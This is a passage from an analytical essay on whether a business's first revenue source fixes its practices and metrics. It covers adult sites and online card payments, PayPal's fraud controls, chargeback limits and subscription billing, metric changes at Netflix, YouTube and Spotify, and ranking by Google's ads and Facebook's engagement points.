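In the summer of 1994, the New York Times reported what it called the first secure card purchase online, according to Techdirt's *Error 402*. The seller, NetMarket, was not an adult business. Dan Kohn founded it as a college student and then built it up with friends in a rented house in New Hampshire, according to The History of the Web's *Three Attempts at Making Payments Secure*. Digital Trends repeats the common claim that adult sites had to adopt safer payment methods "years before Amazon or eBay came around", but offers no source. Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995,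 only a year after NetMarket's sale, which makes a lead of several years unlikely.

Accounts that credit the adult industry with developing online payments often name two men. One is Richard Gordon, whom the Norwegian magazine Teknovatoren calls one of the first people to enable transactions on the web, through his company Electronic Card Systems. The magazine says demand was strongest from pornography sites but cites no source. A contemporary report, American Banker's *Firm Building Private Authentication Service To Fight On-Line Fraud*, confirms that Gordon ran the company, by then renamed creditcards.com, and that it served small online merchants. Most of them were mail-order and telephone-order businesses, and the article doesn't mention adult sites. Such sites may still have been among his clients, since a processor had little reason to advertise them to bankers.

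In 1989 a company selling psychic readings and horoscopes by telephone hired Gordon because it had severe chargeback problems. He called several hundred customers who had disputed charges. Some didn't recognize the transaction, and others routinely asked their banks to cancel small charges. A dispute rate therefore includes forgotten purchases and customers who want their money back, as well as stolen cards. Gordon, who was selling a remedy, said that his online clients had "astronomical" rates. But Visa told American Banker that rates on the internet were no higher than elsewhere.

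The other man is Christopher Mallick. Teknovatoren credits his company ePassporte with the first real-time credit card check, but names Mallick himself as the source. Shops had been getting electronic card approval within seconds since the 1980s, so at most he was early in doing it on the web.

Adult sites were willing to pay for online services, and could charge for their own when few other sites could. *The Devil His Due*, an early-2000s essay for web designers in A List Apart, describes free "tours" that led visitors to subscriptions of $25 to $40 a month or more. It gives the industry's reported income as $2 billion a year. Teknovatoren's figure for 1999 is $1.3 billion, or 8 percent of online commerce, which would still leave 92 percent from other sources.

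Some operators used the free tour to charge visitors who hadn't knowingly agreed to pay. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New York's attorney general sued Crescent Publishing Group, alleging that its adult sites asked for a card number as proof of age and then billed for membership. The practice of charging people until they object is older than adult sites. Book and record clubs had sent members goods by default for decades, and the FTC had regulated them since 1973.

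### PayPal's fraud losses

PayPal began in October 1999 as a free way to send money to anyone with an email address. It paid new users $5 to $10 to join and grew from 12,000 users to 2.2 million in the first half of 2000. It started charging business accounts that June.

PayPal was also convenient for thieves with stolen card numbers. Between July and October 2000, one episode of fraud led to $5.7 million in chargebacks before recoveries, 64 percent of that year's total from unauthorized card use. Late that year MasterCard threatened to cut PayPal off unless it changed some practices, and in early 2001 it fined the company for excessive chargebacks.

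PayPal built two fraud systems. ILYA used the characteristics of accounts and transactions to stop suspicious money from entering or leaving PayPal, and IGOR looked for patterns among accounts and payments once money was inside. PayPal also verified bank accounts by making two deposits of 1 to 99 cents and asking the user to enter both amounts as a four-digit code. Until users did this, PayPal limited their spending.

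| Quarter | Payment volume ($ million) | Share paid by credit card | Provision for losses ($ million) | Provision as share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2000 | 249 | 81% | 2.6 | 1.04% |
| Q3 2000 | 423 | 74% | 5.1 | 1.21% |
| Q4 2000 | 544 | 57% | 3.3 | 0.61% |
| Q1 2001 | 643 | 49% | 3.1 | 0.48% |
| Q2 2001 | 747 | 51% | 2.4 | 0.33% |
| Q3 2001 | 925 | 53% | 4.2 | 0.45% |
| Q4 2001 | 1,206 | 52% | 5.1 | 0.42% |

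The figures come from PayPal's annual report and show money set aside for losses, not losses already suffered. The loss rate fell by about two thirds in a little over a year. Customers switching from cards to bank transfers explains only part of the fall. Even if every loss had come from a card payment, the rate per dollar of card payments would have halved, from 1.6 percent in the third quarter of 2000 to 0.8 percent at the end of 2001. PayPal's explanation, that its controls worked, is therefore plausible.

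PayPal wanted to increase payment volume, on which it earned its fees, so it kept its loss rate low enough to protect its margin and satisfy the card networks rather than as low as possible. In June 2001, in its best quarter for losses, it raised the initial card spending limit for unverified users from $250 to $1,000. It warned investors that losses might rise as a result, and they did in the next quarter.

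### Auctions and gambling

Auctions made up 66.9 percent of PayPal's volume in 2001. PayPal estimated that, at the end of that year, 71 percent of eBay's listings accepted PayPal and 25 percent accepted eBay's own payment service. PayPal listed its shares in February 2002, and eBay completed its purchase of the company on October 3, according to eBay (2002).

eBay's purchase of PayPal didn't reduce PayPal's dependence on auctions. American Banker's *eBay Puts Its Mark on PayPal* reports that in the fourth quarter of 2002 auctions still made up 66 percent of PayPal's volume, and about 60 percent of its revenue came from eBay transactions. Volume from October 4 to the end of the year was $2.14 billion, 77 percent more than in the whole fourth quarter of 2001 (eBay, 2003).

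Gambling was a much smaller business. At the end of 2001 PayPal classed 569 accounts as "higher risk", mostly online casinos and companies serving them. These accounts received 3.9 percent of PayPal's payment volume that year. PayPal charged them 3.4 to 3.9 percent plus 30 cents, investigated their owners, and usually held back 10 to 15 percent of their incoming payments against future chargebacks.

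eBay announced that it would end this business when it agreed to buy PayPal. News reports in July 2002 disagreed about how much revenue it was giving up. An Associated Press story on the website of PayPal (2002) put it at nearly 8 percent, and CRN's *eBay Buying Online Payment Provider PayPal* at nearly 15. The lower figure fits PayPal's accounts better. On about $137 million of payments in 2001, even the highest listed fees would have earned some $5.7 million, a little over 5 percent of revenue. Withdrawal and currency fees from foreign casinos could bring the share close to 8 percent, but 15 would have required very fast growth in early 2002.

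eBay's reason was possible legal trouble, according to CRN. It can't have been the dispute rate, because PayPal had reported that customers charged back payments to these merchants at a rate not materially higher than others. (PayPal's screening may have kept the rate down.) Adult subscriptions hardly figured at all. PayPal added a recurring payment feature in 2001 that it thought adult sites might like, but all uses of the feature together made up 0.1 percent of volume in the second half of the year.

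### Dispute limits and the "high-risk" label

Card companies still police merchants' dispute rates. Mastercard's program for excessive chargebacks flags a merchant with at least 100 chargebacks in a month and a chargeback rate of at least 1.5 percent, according to TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*. Visa merged its fraud and dispute programs in June 2025 (Visa, 2025). It now adds up a month's fraud reports and disputes on payments made without the card present, and divides the total by the number of completed payments. For merchants in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region, the limit was 2.2 percent until April 1, 2026, when Visa cut it to 1.5 percent.

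Visa also sets stricter limits for acquirers. It flags an acquirer when the rate across all its merchants reaches 0.5 percent. Suppose an acquirer serves ten merchants of equal size, nine with a rate of 0.4 percent and one with 1.4 percent. The last merchant is within its own limit, but it raises the average to 0.5 percent. The acquirer's easiest remedy is to drop that merchant. An acquirer that expects trouble from a whole industry may turn away merchants in that industry.

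Adult sites were already getting this treatment by 2002. American Banker's *X-Rated Perils* recounts that around then Visa and MasterCard made acquirers check the merchants behind companies that pooled payments from many small websites. One such company, iBill, had revenues of $43 million in 2003 and faced a Visa charge of $100,000 a month over its chargebacks. In 2004 the processor First Data stopped handling iBill's payments, saying that adult entertainment was "inconsistent with our core values".

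Mallick, who by then ran iBill's competitor Epoch, rejected the term "high-risk". He put his company's chargeback rate at about 0.5 percent of volume and said that adult sites had fewer chargebacks than other online merchants. He had an interest in saying so, and iBill's troubles suggest otherwise. The two cases suggest that the chargeback rate depended heavily on how well the processor controlled it, and that being an adult site was therefore a poor predictor of chargebacks. But First Data's reason would apply at any chargeback rate.

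The same thing happened to game stores in 2025. In July, after the Australian campaign group Collective Shout lobbied payment companies, Valve removed some adult games from Steam, the largest store for PC games. It also banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. A smaller store, itch.io, hid its adult games from search. Mastercard said on August 1 that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule on damage to the brand. Both statements can be true, since Mastercard deals with acquirers and processors rather than stores. The rule Valve described concerns reputation, so a store couldn't satisfy it by reducing chargebacks.

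Adult sites were among the first businesses to pay for online card processing, but payment companies now restrict them. Being early gave these sites no lasting influence over the rules. Once other shops came online, a bank or card network could refuse adult sites and lose little revenue, while keeping them risked offending much larger customers.

### Subscriptions that are hard to cancel

Regulators call it a *negative option* when a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay, as when a free trial becomes a monthly charge. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) traces how the practice spread well beyond its early users. A US Senate investigation that began in 2009 found that three companies had enrolled online shoppers in membership clubs, using card numbers passed on by the shops they had just bought from. The practice had brought in over $1 billion, and customers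 had made 1.4 million chargeback requests between 2006 and 2008.

Congress responded in 2010 with the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. It requires online sellers to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The act covers any online subscription, including those for chatbots. In April 2020, Visa added its own rules for free trials, which require merchants to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge.

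In October 2024 the FTC adopted a broader rule that would have made cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. That left the FTC with its 1973 rule, which covers only plans that work like book clubs. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) cites a 2024 staff estimate that just 25 sellers fell under it. The agency started again with that notice, in March 2026, by asking for comments.

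Cities and states have their own rules on subscriptions. New York City's took effect on October 1, 2026, and requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026). *New York City Makes It Easy to Cancel Subscriptions* (Bhat, 2026) describes it as the first such rule from a city.

Companies still make subscriptions hard to cancel because it is profitable, and that explains the practice even at companies with no history with adult sites. In January 2026, for example, the FTC accused the advice site JustAnswer of advertising access for $1 to $5 and then charging up to $125 a month.

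### Verdicts on the four tests

The claim fails for the two practices that people most often trace to adult sites, because both are older than those sites. Telephone sellers had trouble with chargebacks by 1989, and record clubs charged customers by default long before the web. PayPal built its fraud systems after it had its first customers, but it did so in response to a liability rule that was older than the company.

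There is good evidence of why PayPal built its fraud controls, including contracts that made it bear the losses, a fine, and a description of the controls. These documents connect the controls to the cost of disputes and the demands of card networks. There is no comparable evidence that anyone chose a dispute limit or a billing rule because adult sites were paying.

Dispute limits have outlasted several generations of customers, from telephone psychics to auction sellers. Although this seems to pass the persistence test, the current-revenue explanation also predicts it, because online sellers and their banks still bear much of the loss from disputes and so still have the original reason to watch the rate. The "high-risk" label is closer to lock-in, because companies kept applying it to merchants whose reported dispute rates were ordinary, but banks also had current legal and reputational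 reasons to keep it.

PayPal could easily change its own rules, and it quadrupled a spending limit when it wanted more volume. Leaving the card system was much harder. A bank transfer cost PayPal 3 cents, against $1.12 for an average card payment, so it urged customers to pay from their bank accounts. Bank payments rose from nothing in mid-2000 to 27 percent of volume in early 2001, then slipped to 25 percent, while cards kept about half. PayPal thought some senders preferred cards because they could dispute a charge. Buyers wanted that protection, so a seller who refused cards to avoid chargebacks would have lost sales.

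## Streaming, 1995 to 2026: how targets moved when the revenue changed

Streaming companies have dropped old targets quickly. Netflix spent years predicting customers' star ratings for films, but became much less interested in ratings once it could see what people watched. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time on a single day in March 2012. Both changes count against the strong claim that the first revenue source fixes the target. They give only limited support to the current-revenue explanation, because the same kind of customer was paying before and after each change.

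### Who paid for early web video

In 1995 most websites could offer video only as a file to download. A one-megabyte clip, enough for a few seconds of poor footage, took almost five minutes over a fast home modem. Streaming software shortened the wait by playing the start of a file while the rest was still arriving. The Seattle company Progressive Networks, later RealNetworks, released its audio player in April 1995 and carried a live baseball broadcast that September. It added video in 1997. Broadcasters were among its first users.

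Adult sites spent part of their subscription income on video, and at least one developed its own technology. The performer Danni Ashe, who opened a subscription site in 1995, offered a streaming system called DanniVision that needed no separate player. But the software that spread came from RealNetworks, Microsoft, Apple and Macromedia, whose Flash player YouTube used when it opened in 2005. The usual stories about adult sites inventing web video rest on anecdotes like Ashe's. They include no specification or contract linking adult customers to the design of those widely used players, of the kind that links RCA's football request to the four-hour video recorder. There is much better evidence that adult sites supplied traffic and money than that they shaped the technology.

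Some of these sites also sold live video by the minute, so their revenue depended directly on viewing time. Netflix and YouTube came to optimize viewing time too, but they arrived at that target differently, and both have described how in some detail.

### Netflix and the star ratings

Netflix began renting DVDs by mail in 1998 and moved to a monthly fee the next year. Members rated films from one to five stars, and software called Cinematch used the ratings to predict what else they would like. In 2006 the company offered $1 million to anyone who could make the predictions 10 percent more accurate. It released about 100 million past ratings for contestants to learn from and kept others hidden for scoring.

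Netflix measured accuracy in the contest with a single number, the root mean squared error. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's account, describes it loosely as the average error, so that predicting three stars for a film rated four gives an error of one. To calculate it exactly, you square each error, average the squares and take the square root. If the software is exactly right about one film, one star off on a second and three stars off on a third, the squares are 0, 1 and 9, their average is 3.33, and the root is 1.83. The plain average error would be 1.33, so a few large errors worsen the score more than many small ones.

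Cinematch had an error of 0.9514 stars on the ratings behind the public leaderboard. Predicting each film's average rating for every customer gave an error of about 1.05. Cinematch's personalization had reduced the error by about a tenth of a star, and the prize required contestants to reduce it by almost as much again, to 0.8563.

Contestants improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5 percent in the first 18 months, but the remaining gain took until July 2009. The winning team reached 10.06 percent and submitted its entry 20 minutes before a rival with a matching score, according to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009). Netflix said the gain doubled customer satisfaction with recommendations, which is a large effect for an improvement of a tenth of a star.

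### From stars to hours

Netflix started streaming in 2007. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), company executives Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the time when star ratings were the focus had "long passed". They explained that in the DVD business, a rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film. With streaming, Netflix could record what members played, when and on which device, and which recommendations they ignored.

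Better data explains much of the change, and the revenue model explains less, since members paid by the month in both periods. But delivery costs changed. Every extra disc cost Netflix postage and handling, so it had reason to discourage its heaviest users, and in 2005 it acknowledged giving shipping priority to the members who rented least. An extra hour of streaming costs very little to deliver, so Netflix now had reason to want more heavy users.

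In 2015 all of Netflix's revenue came from monthly fees, and members could cancel easily. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt therefore thought that maximizing revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members got from the service. Better recommendations directly affect only current members, so retention was the main thing to measure. But retention was already so high that even a very good change might raise it by only 0.1 percentage points.

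If half the members in a test stay subscribed, Netflix needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a change that small, such as the difference between 50.05 and 49.95 percent. With groups of that size, chance alone typically produces a gap of 0.05 percentage points, so a gap of 0.1 points is just large enough to distinguish from chance.

Netflix therefore added hours of viewing as a proxy for retention, because the two were strongly correlated and more A/B tests raised hours than raised retention. It judged the tests, which usually ran for two to six months, on both hours and cancellations. When retention rose but viewing didn't, staff tended to suspect chance and run the test again, and the gain usually didn't repeat.

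A correlation between viewing and staying doesn't prove that pushing people to watch more makes them stay, because people who love the catalog will do both. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also admit that counting hours greatly overvalues long television series, since one good suggestion might fill an evening or several weeks. Still, cancellations gave Netflix a check on the proxy that a free service doesn't get from its revenue, because a member who watches for hours and regrets it can stop paying.

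The old target left some traces. In 2015 Netflix still used algorithms from the prize to predict star ratings, but the predictions had become just another detail displayed beside a film. In 2017 it replaced the stars with thumbs up and down.

### What advertising changed at Netflix

In November 2022 Netflix introduced a cheaper plan with advertisements, at $6.99 a month in the United States. Netflix earns advertising revenue from each extra hour that members on this plan watch, whether or not it affects their decision to renew. If targets follow current revenue, Netflix should have begun to give viewing hours more weight.

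Netflix's public reporting shifted from subscriber numbers toward viewing time and advertising audience. In April 2024 it told shareholders that it would stop publishing quarterly subscriber numbers from 2025, and called time spent its best proxy for customer satisfaction. In November 2025 it adopted a new audience figure for advertisers, which takes the number of members who watched at least a minute of ads in a month and multiplies it by the estimated number of viewers per household.

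This evidence is weaker than it looks because Netflix had been optimizing for hours watched for years before it sold an ad, and advertising brought in only about $1.5 billion of its $45 billion revenue in 2025. Public reporting also may not match what engineers maximize. Research on Netflix's recommendations still uses the older measure, engagement. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that engagement would fall by 4 percent if Netflix went back to matrix factorization, a method central to the prize-winning entries, and by 12 percent if it recommended by popularity. Neither figure measures whether members would be less satisfied.

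### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube changed its target while still earning most of its money from advertisers. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, his team's software maximized clicks, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Views surged, but someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about it. If the viewer then tried three more videos like that one, the software counted all four clicks as successes.

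Goodrow argued for watch time instead and won after six months, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which retells the story from a book by the investor John Doerr. On March 15, 2012, YouTube changed its recommendations, and views fell by about 20 percent in a day. One creator phoned to say he would have to go back to work because he could no longer pay his mortgage. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported that search results moved to watch time later that year.

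YouTube gave creators two reasons in August 2012: that people who watch for longer are happier with what they have found, and that longer viewing creates more chances to earn revenue. Goodrow made the second point more directly to Business Insider, saying that more time on the site means more ads seen and more money for YouTube. Both reasons favored the same metric, so we can't tell which one led YouTube to choose it.

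Advertisers may have wanted the change too. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that they weren't keen to appear beside misleading videos. It also reported that total viewing time had fallen, while YouTube said it had risen immediately. Softpedia's figures show average time per video rising from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95. With 20 percent fewer views, that would mean total time fell by about 7 percent. YouTube was apparently willing to risk a short-term fall in the figures its creators and advertisers knew best.

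### A billion hours a day

That autumn YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level then. According to The Information, managers told staff that this goal would matter more than other metrics, including revenue. YouTube reached it in October 2016 and announced it in *You know what's cool?* (2017) as a sign that viewers were enjoying themselves.

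YouTube's goal is a clear example of a proxy turning into a norm. Paul Covington, an engineer on its recommendation system, told a conference in 2017 how his team chose its target: "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric." The team then increased it. The quotation comes from a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, for which reporters spoke to more than twenty current and recent employees.

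Several of those employees had proposed limits on what the system promoted. Before he left in 2016, the engineer Yonatan Zunger suggested that YouTube keep videos that almost broke its rules but stop recommending them. YouTube refused, then adopted much the same policy in January 2019. Former staff blamed the company's fear of reducing engagement. YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else.

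That fear may have been mistaken. Goodrow later wrote, in a post for YouTube, that when the company demoted tabloid-style videos, which it began doing in 2015, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. If so, YouTube had some evidence that restraint did little harm to watch time at about the time it turned Zunger down. This comes close to what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, in which people fail to make a known and feasible improvement. But the figure is the company's own, and tabloid videos differ from near-violations.

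### Did satisfaction surveys change the recommendations?

YouTube began to give user satisfaction more weight in late 2016, and it has used several names for the new measures. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that the company was still deciding how one of these measures worked and wouldn't say whether it had abandoned watch time.

Goodrow's 2021 post is more specific. Viewers rate some videos from one to five stars in a survey, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". If someone watches one video for 30 minutes and gives it two stars, then watches another for 10 minutes and gives it five, only the 10 minutes count. Most people skip the survey, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. Engineers test the model on real survey answers that they kept out of its training.

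*Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a later YouTube system whose stated objective is long-term satisfaction. The system combines predictions of short-term behavior to work towards that objective. YouTube now lists maximizing long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the algorithm's two goals.

None of this shows how much the surveys changed what people see. The best-known result in Goodrow's post is that after YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, viewers in the United States spent 70 percent less time on those recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. But YouTube identified those videos with human evaluators and software trained on their judgments, not surveys. Surveys would have worked poorly for this, since people who believe the Earth is flat may give five stars to a video that agrees with them.

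The Mozilla Foundation has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of wellbeing, and two audits show that viewing time remains a strong influence on its recommendations. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) tested simulated users on short videos about four geopolitical themes. Recommendations stayed closer to the theme for users that lingered on relevant videos than for those that watched every video briefly. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that YouTube favors videos with high engagement, and does so more strongly for Shorts than for ordinary videos. When a simulated viewer watched every Short to the end, every fifth video was usually an advertisement.

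Both audits varied how long the viewer watched but not the viewer's survey answers. They show that watch time still matters, but a system that heavily weighted predicted satisfaction could produce the same results.

### Spotify and the 30-second stream

Recorded music went through a larger change of revenue model than either video company did. A CD buyer paid once, and the label earned the same however often the buyer played it. Spotify, which launched in 2008, puts subscription and advertising income into pools and divides the rights holders' portion mostly by share of streams. A play counts as a stream after 30 seconds.

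Two incentives follow from this rule. A listener who skips after 25 seconds earns the artist nothing, so a song benefits from reaching something attractive early. And after 30 seconds, length brings no extra pay. An hour of three-minute songs produces 20 streams and an hour of four-minute songs produces 15, so the shorter songs earn a third more from the same listening time. (People don't fill a fixed hour in practice, and a longer song that they replay more often could still earn more.)

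Some people have exploited the rule openly. In 2014 the band Vulfpeck released an album of silent tracks, each just over 30 seconds long, and asked fans to stream it while they slept. It earned about $20,000 before Spotify took it down. Others cut recordings of rain or white noise into very short tracks. In 2024 Spotify kept the 30-second threshold but began requiring such recordings to last at least two minutes. It also stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year.

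The effect on ordinary songs is harder to establish. The music theorist Hubert Léveillé Gauvin measured 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average introduction shrank from over 20 seconds to about 5. Streaming, which people often cite as the cause, may have continued this decline but can't have started it, because introductions began getting shorter two decades before Spotify opened. Radio stations and portable players had already made it easy for listeners to switch away from a song.

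Song length fits the timing better. The news site Quartz found that the average song on the Billboard Hot 100 fell from 3 minutes 50 seconds in 2013 to about 3 minutes 30 in 2018, while streaming was becoming the industry's main source of income. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the royalty rule from changes in fashion, such as the rise of hip-hop, or from listeners' new ability to skip songs freely. Isolating the effect of the 30-second threshold would require a comparison between services with different payment rules, or a change in the threshold.

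### What did not change

| Company and period | Main source of revenue | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix, DVDs by mail | Members, by the month | Accuracy of predicted ratings |
| Netflix, streaming to 2022 | Members, by the month | Retention and hours viewed |
| Netflix since November 2022 | Members, with some advertising | Hours viewed, still prominent |
| YouTube to March 2012 | Advertisers | Clicks and views |
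| YouTube, 2012 to 2016 | Advertisers | Watch time |
| YouTube since late 2016 | Advertisers, with some subscriptions | Watch time and predicted satisfaction |

The targets changed more often than the main payers did. Both companies changed their metrics when they found a better way to serve their existing business, either because they had new data or because the old metric was rewarding the wrong videos. The current-revenue explanation is consistent with this if it means that companies keep looking for metrics that produce revenue, not that each revenue model has one natural metric.

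Netflix and YouTube had different payers but both settled on time spent watching, so the metric's convenience may have mattered more than who paid first. Minutes are easy to record and available for every user, and they respond to experiments much faster than renewals do. The revenue model seems to have had more influence on what each company checked minutes against, since Netflix could use cancellations while YouTube had to build a survey.

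### Streaming and the four tests

The strong version does worst at predicting how long targets last. YouTube stopped optimizing for clicks while advertisers were still paying, and Netflix stopped optimizing for predicted ratings while members were still paying by the month. Those sources of revenue can hardly have locked in targets that the companies dropped while the money was still coming in. Netflix did keep optimizing for hours of viewing after it introduced advertising, but advertisers and subscriptions both reward hours, so this doesn't favor either explanation.

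The order test gives mixed results. Revenue came first at both video companies, but at each one the same revenue source preceded two different targets, so the source alone can't explain the choice between them. At Spotify, the timing fits shorter songs but not shorter introductions.

We have unusually direct evidence of how revenue shaped targets at Netflix and YouTube. Netflix executives published their reasoning for why monthly fees led them to target retention, and then hours watched. YouTube told creators that watch time would bring in more revenue. For Spotify, we know the payment rule and have examples of people gaming it, but we are inferring that it affects how most musicians write songs.

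When YouTube dropped its old target, it went through six months of argument, lost a fifth of its views and received some angry phone calls. As a company owned by Google, it could withstand this. Advertisers were still buying ads, so YouTube didn't have to persuade them to pay in a new way. Adding limits to watch time took longer, about three years from Zunger's proposal to the 2019 policy, even though YouTube's own figures suggest that the limits would have reduced viewing only slightly.

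## Search and social media, 1998 to 2026: advertising and engagement-based ranking

In 1998, two years before Google began selling advertisements, its founders predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, made the prediction in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that described their prototype.

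When Sergey Brin and Larry Page searched their prototype for "cellular phone", the top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have difficulty justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when someone typed the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that name, and a better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary. Brin and Page expected users to punish obvious bias, such as selling the top results. They thought search engines could keep giving friendly companies a small boost because it was hard to detect. As a remedy, they proposed a transparent search engine run by academics.

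### Google after the warning

Google opened its self-service advertising system in October 2000. It labeled the ads, kept them apart from the ordinary results and didn't sell places among those results. In 2002 it began charging advertisers by the click and ranking ads by the bid multiplied by the chance of a click. Suppose 1 percent of searchers click an ad with a $1 bid, and 4 percent click an ad with a 40-cent bid. If both advertisers pay what they bid, Google earns an average of 1 cent each time the first ad appears and 1.6 cents each time the second does. The second ad ranks higher despite its lower bid, so Google profits from showing ads that people find relevant.

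Because advertisers paid by the click, Google also had little reason to keep visitors on its pages. For years its published principles included getting people to leave its site as quickly as possible. But it had reason to want more searches. In early 2019, when search revenue was running below target, Google's advertising managers pressed for more queries. Ben Gomes, the head of search, pointed out in an email that Google could easily increase queries in ways that hurt users, for example by turning off spelling correction. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, cited a 2020 internal study indicating that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue.

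Brin and Page were therefore right about the temptation. The email and the study suggest that competition was no longer much of a safeguard against it. They don't establish that Google gave in, and Gomes was arguing against doing so.

### What a minute in the feed is worth

Social networks show ads in a *feed*, a continuous list of posts that software chooses for each user. The feed's daily revenue is roughly the number of users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad. For example, if a network has one million users who each spend 30 minutes a day on it and see one ad every two minutes, it shows 15 million ads a day. At half a cent per ad, the company earns $75,000 a day. If it gets users to stay 5 percent longer, or 90 seconds each, it earns another $3,750 a day, almost $1.4 million a year.

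A network that charged each user $2.25 a month would also earn $75,000 a day, but the extra 90 seconds would add no revenue unless they affected who renewed.

| Change | Daily revenue from ads | Daily revenue from monthly fees |
|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 5% more minutes per user | $78,750 | $75,000 |
| 5% more minutes, but 4% of users leave | $75,600 | $72,000 |
| 5% fewer minutes, but 2% more users | $72,675 | $76,500 |

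The revenue models conflict in the last two rows, where a change that keeps most people on longer but drives a few away can make money for an advertising network and lose money for a subscription one. The difference is smaller in practice than in the table. Extra ad space can lower the price of each ad, many advertisers pay for clicks or purchases rather than views, and a subscription company may still try to increase time spent as a proxy for renewals, as Netflix did. An advertising network also has a reason to retain users, because it loses all the future minutes of anyone who leaves.

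### Ranking by predicted actions

To fill a feed, software first collects the posts that a user could see. Models trained on past behavior then estimate how likely this user is to like each post, comment on it or share it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

score = P(like) × weight of a like + P(comment) × weight of a comment + P(share) × weight of a share + …

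Google's ad auction has a similar form, with the advertiser's bid as the weight. In a feed, the company's staff set the optimization target by choosing the weights, while the models only predict what people will do.

Facebook's weights from 2018 are the best known. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents to describe a point system for what the company called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with something added earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, adds that comments earned 15 to 30 points depending on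 their length, and that single-character comments earned nothing.

Here is how those points would rank two invented posts, leaving out the multipliers:

| Action | Points | Chance for a holiday photo | Chance for a political quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 5% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| Expected points | | 0.80 | 1.50 |

The photo is more than twice as likely to get some response, but the quarrel ranks higher because it attracts comments. If a comment earned five points instead of 30, the photo would rank higher, with a score of 0.55 to the quarrel's 0.50. The formula gives the same points to a comment that congratulates someone as to one that insults them.

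### Why Facebook changed its formula

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the new approach in January 2018 as a sacrifice the company was making for users' wellbeing. He said research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends, and that he expected users to spend less time on Facebook.

Facebook also had a commercial reason for its plan. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. Metz, reporting for CNN Business, found that the company drew up the plan in December 2017 in response to the decline. The two motives overlapped more than critics usually acknowledge. An employee said in an internal training video that people would probably leave the app "if it's bad for them".

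Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Facebook had therefore accepted less time on the site in the hope of keeping its users. This fits a company protecting its future advertising revenue, though not the simplest account of advertising, in which a network always tries to increase the time people currently spend on it. Nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020 came from advertising.

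### What Facebook's researchers found

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. One post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. Articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching users. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own researchers were finding much the same.

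In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed Facebook's new ranking formula. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties had a stake in the matter, and politics in both countries may have become harsher anyway. The researchers had better evidence on the mechanism, because they could see that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also found a benefit in the formula's preference for close connections, since users considered posts from close friends and family more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

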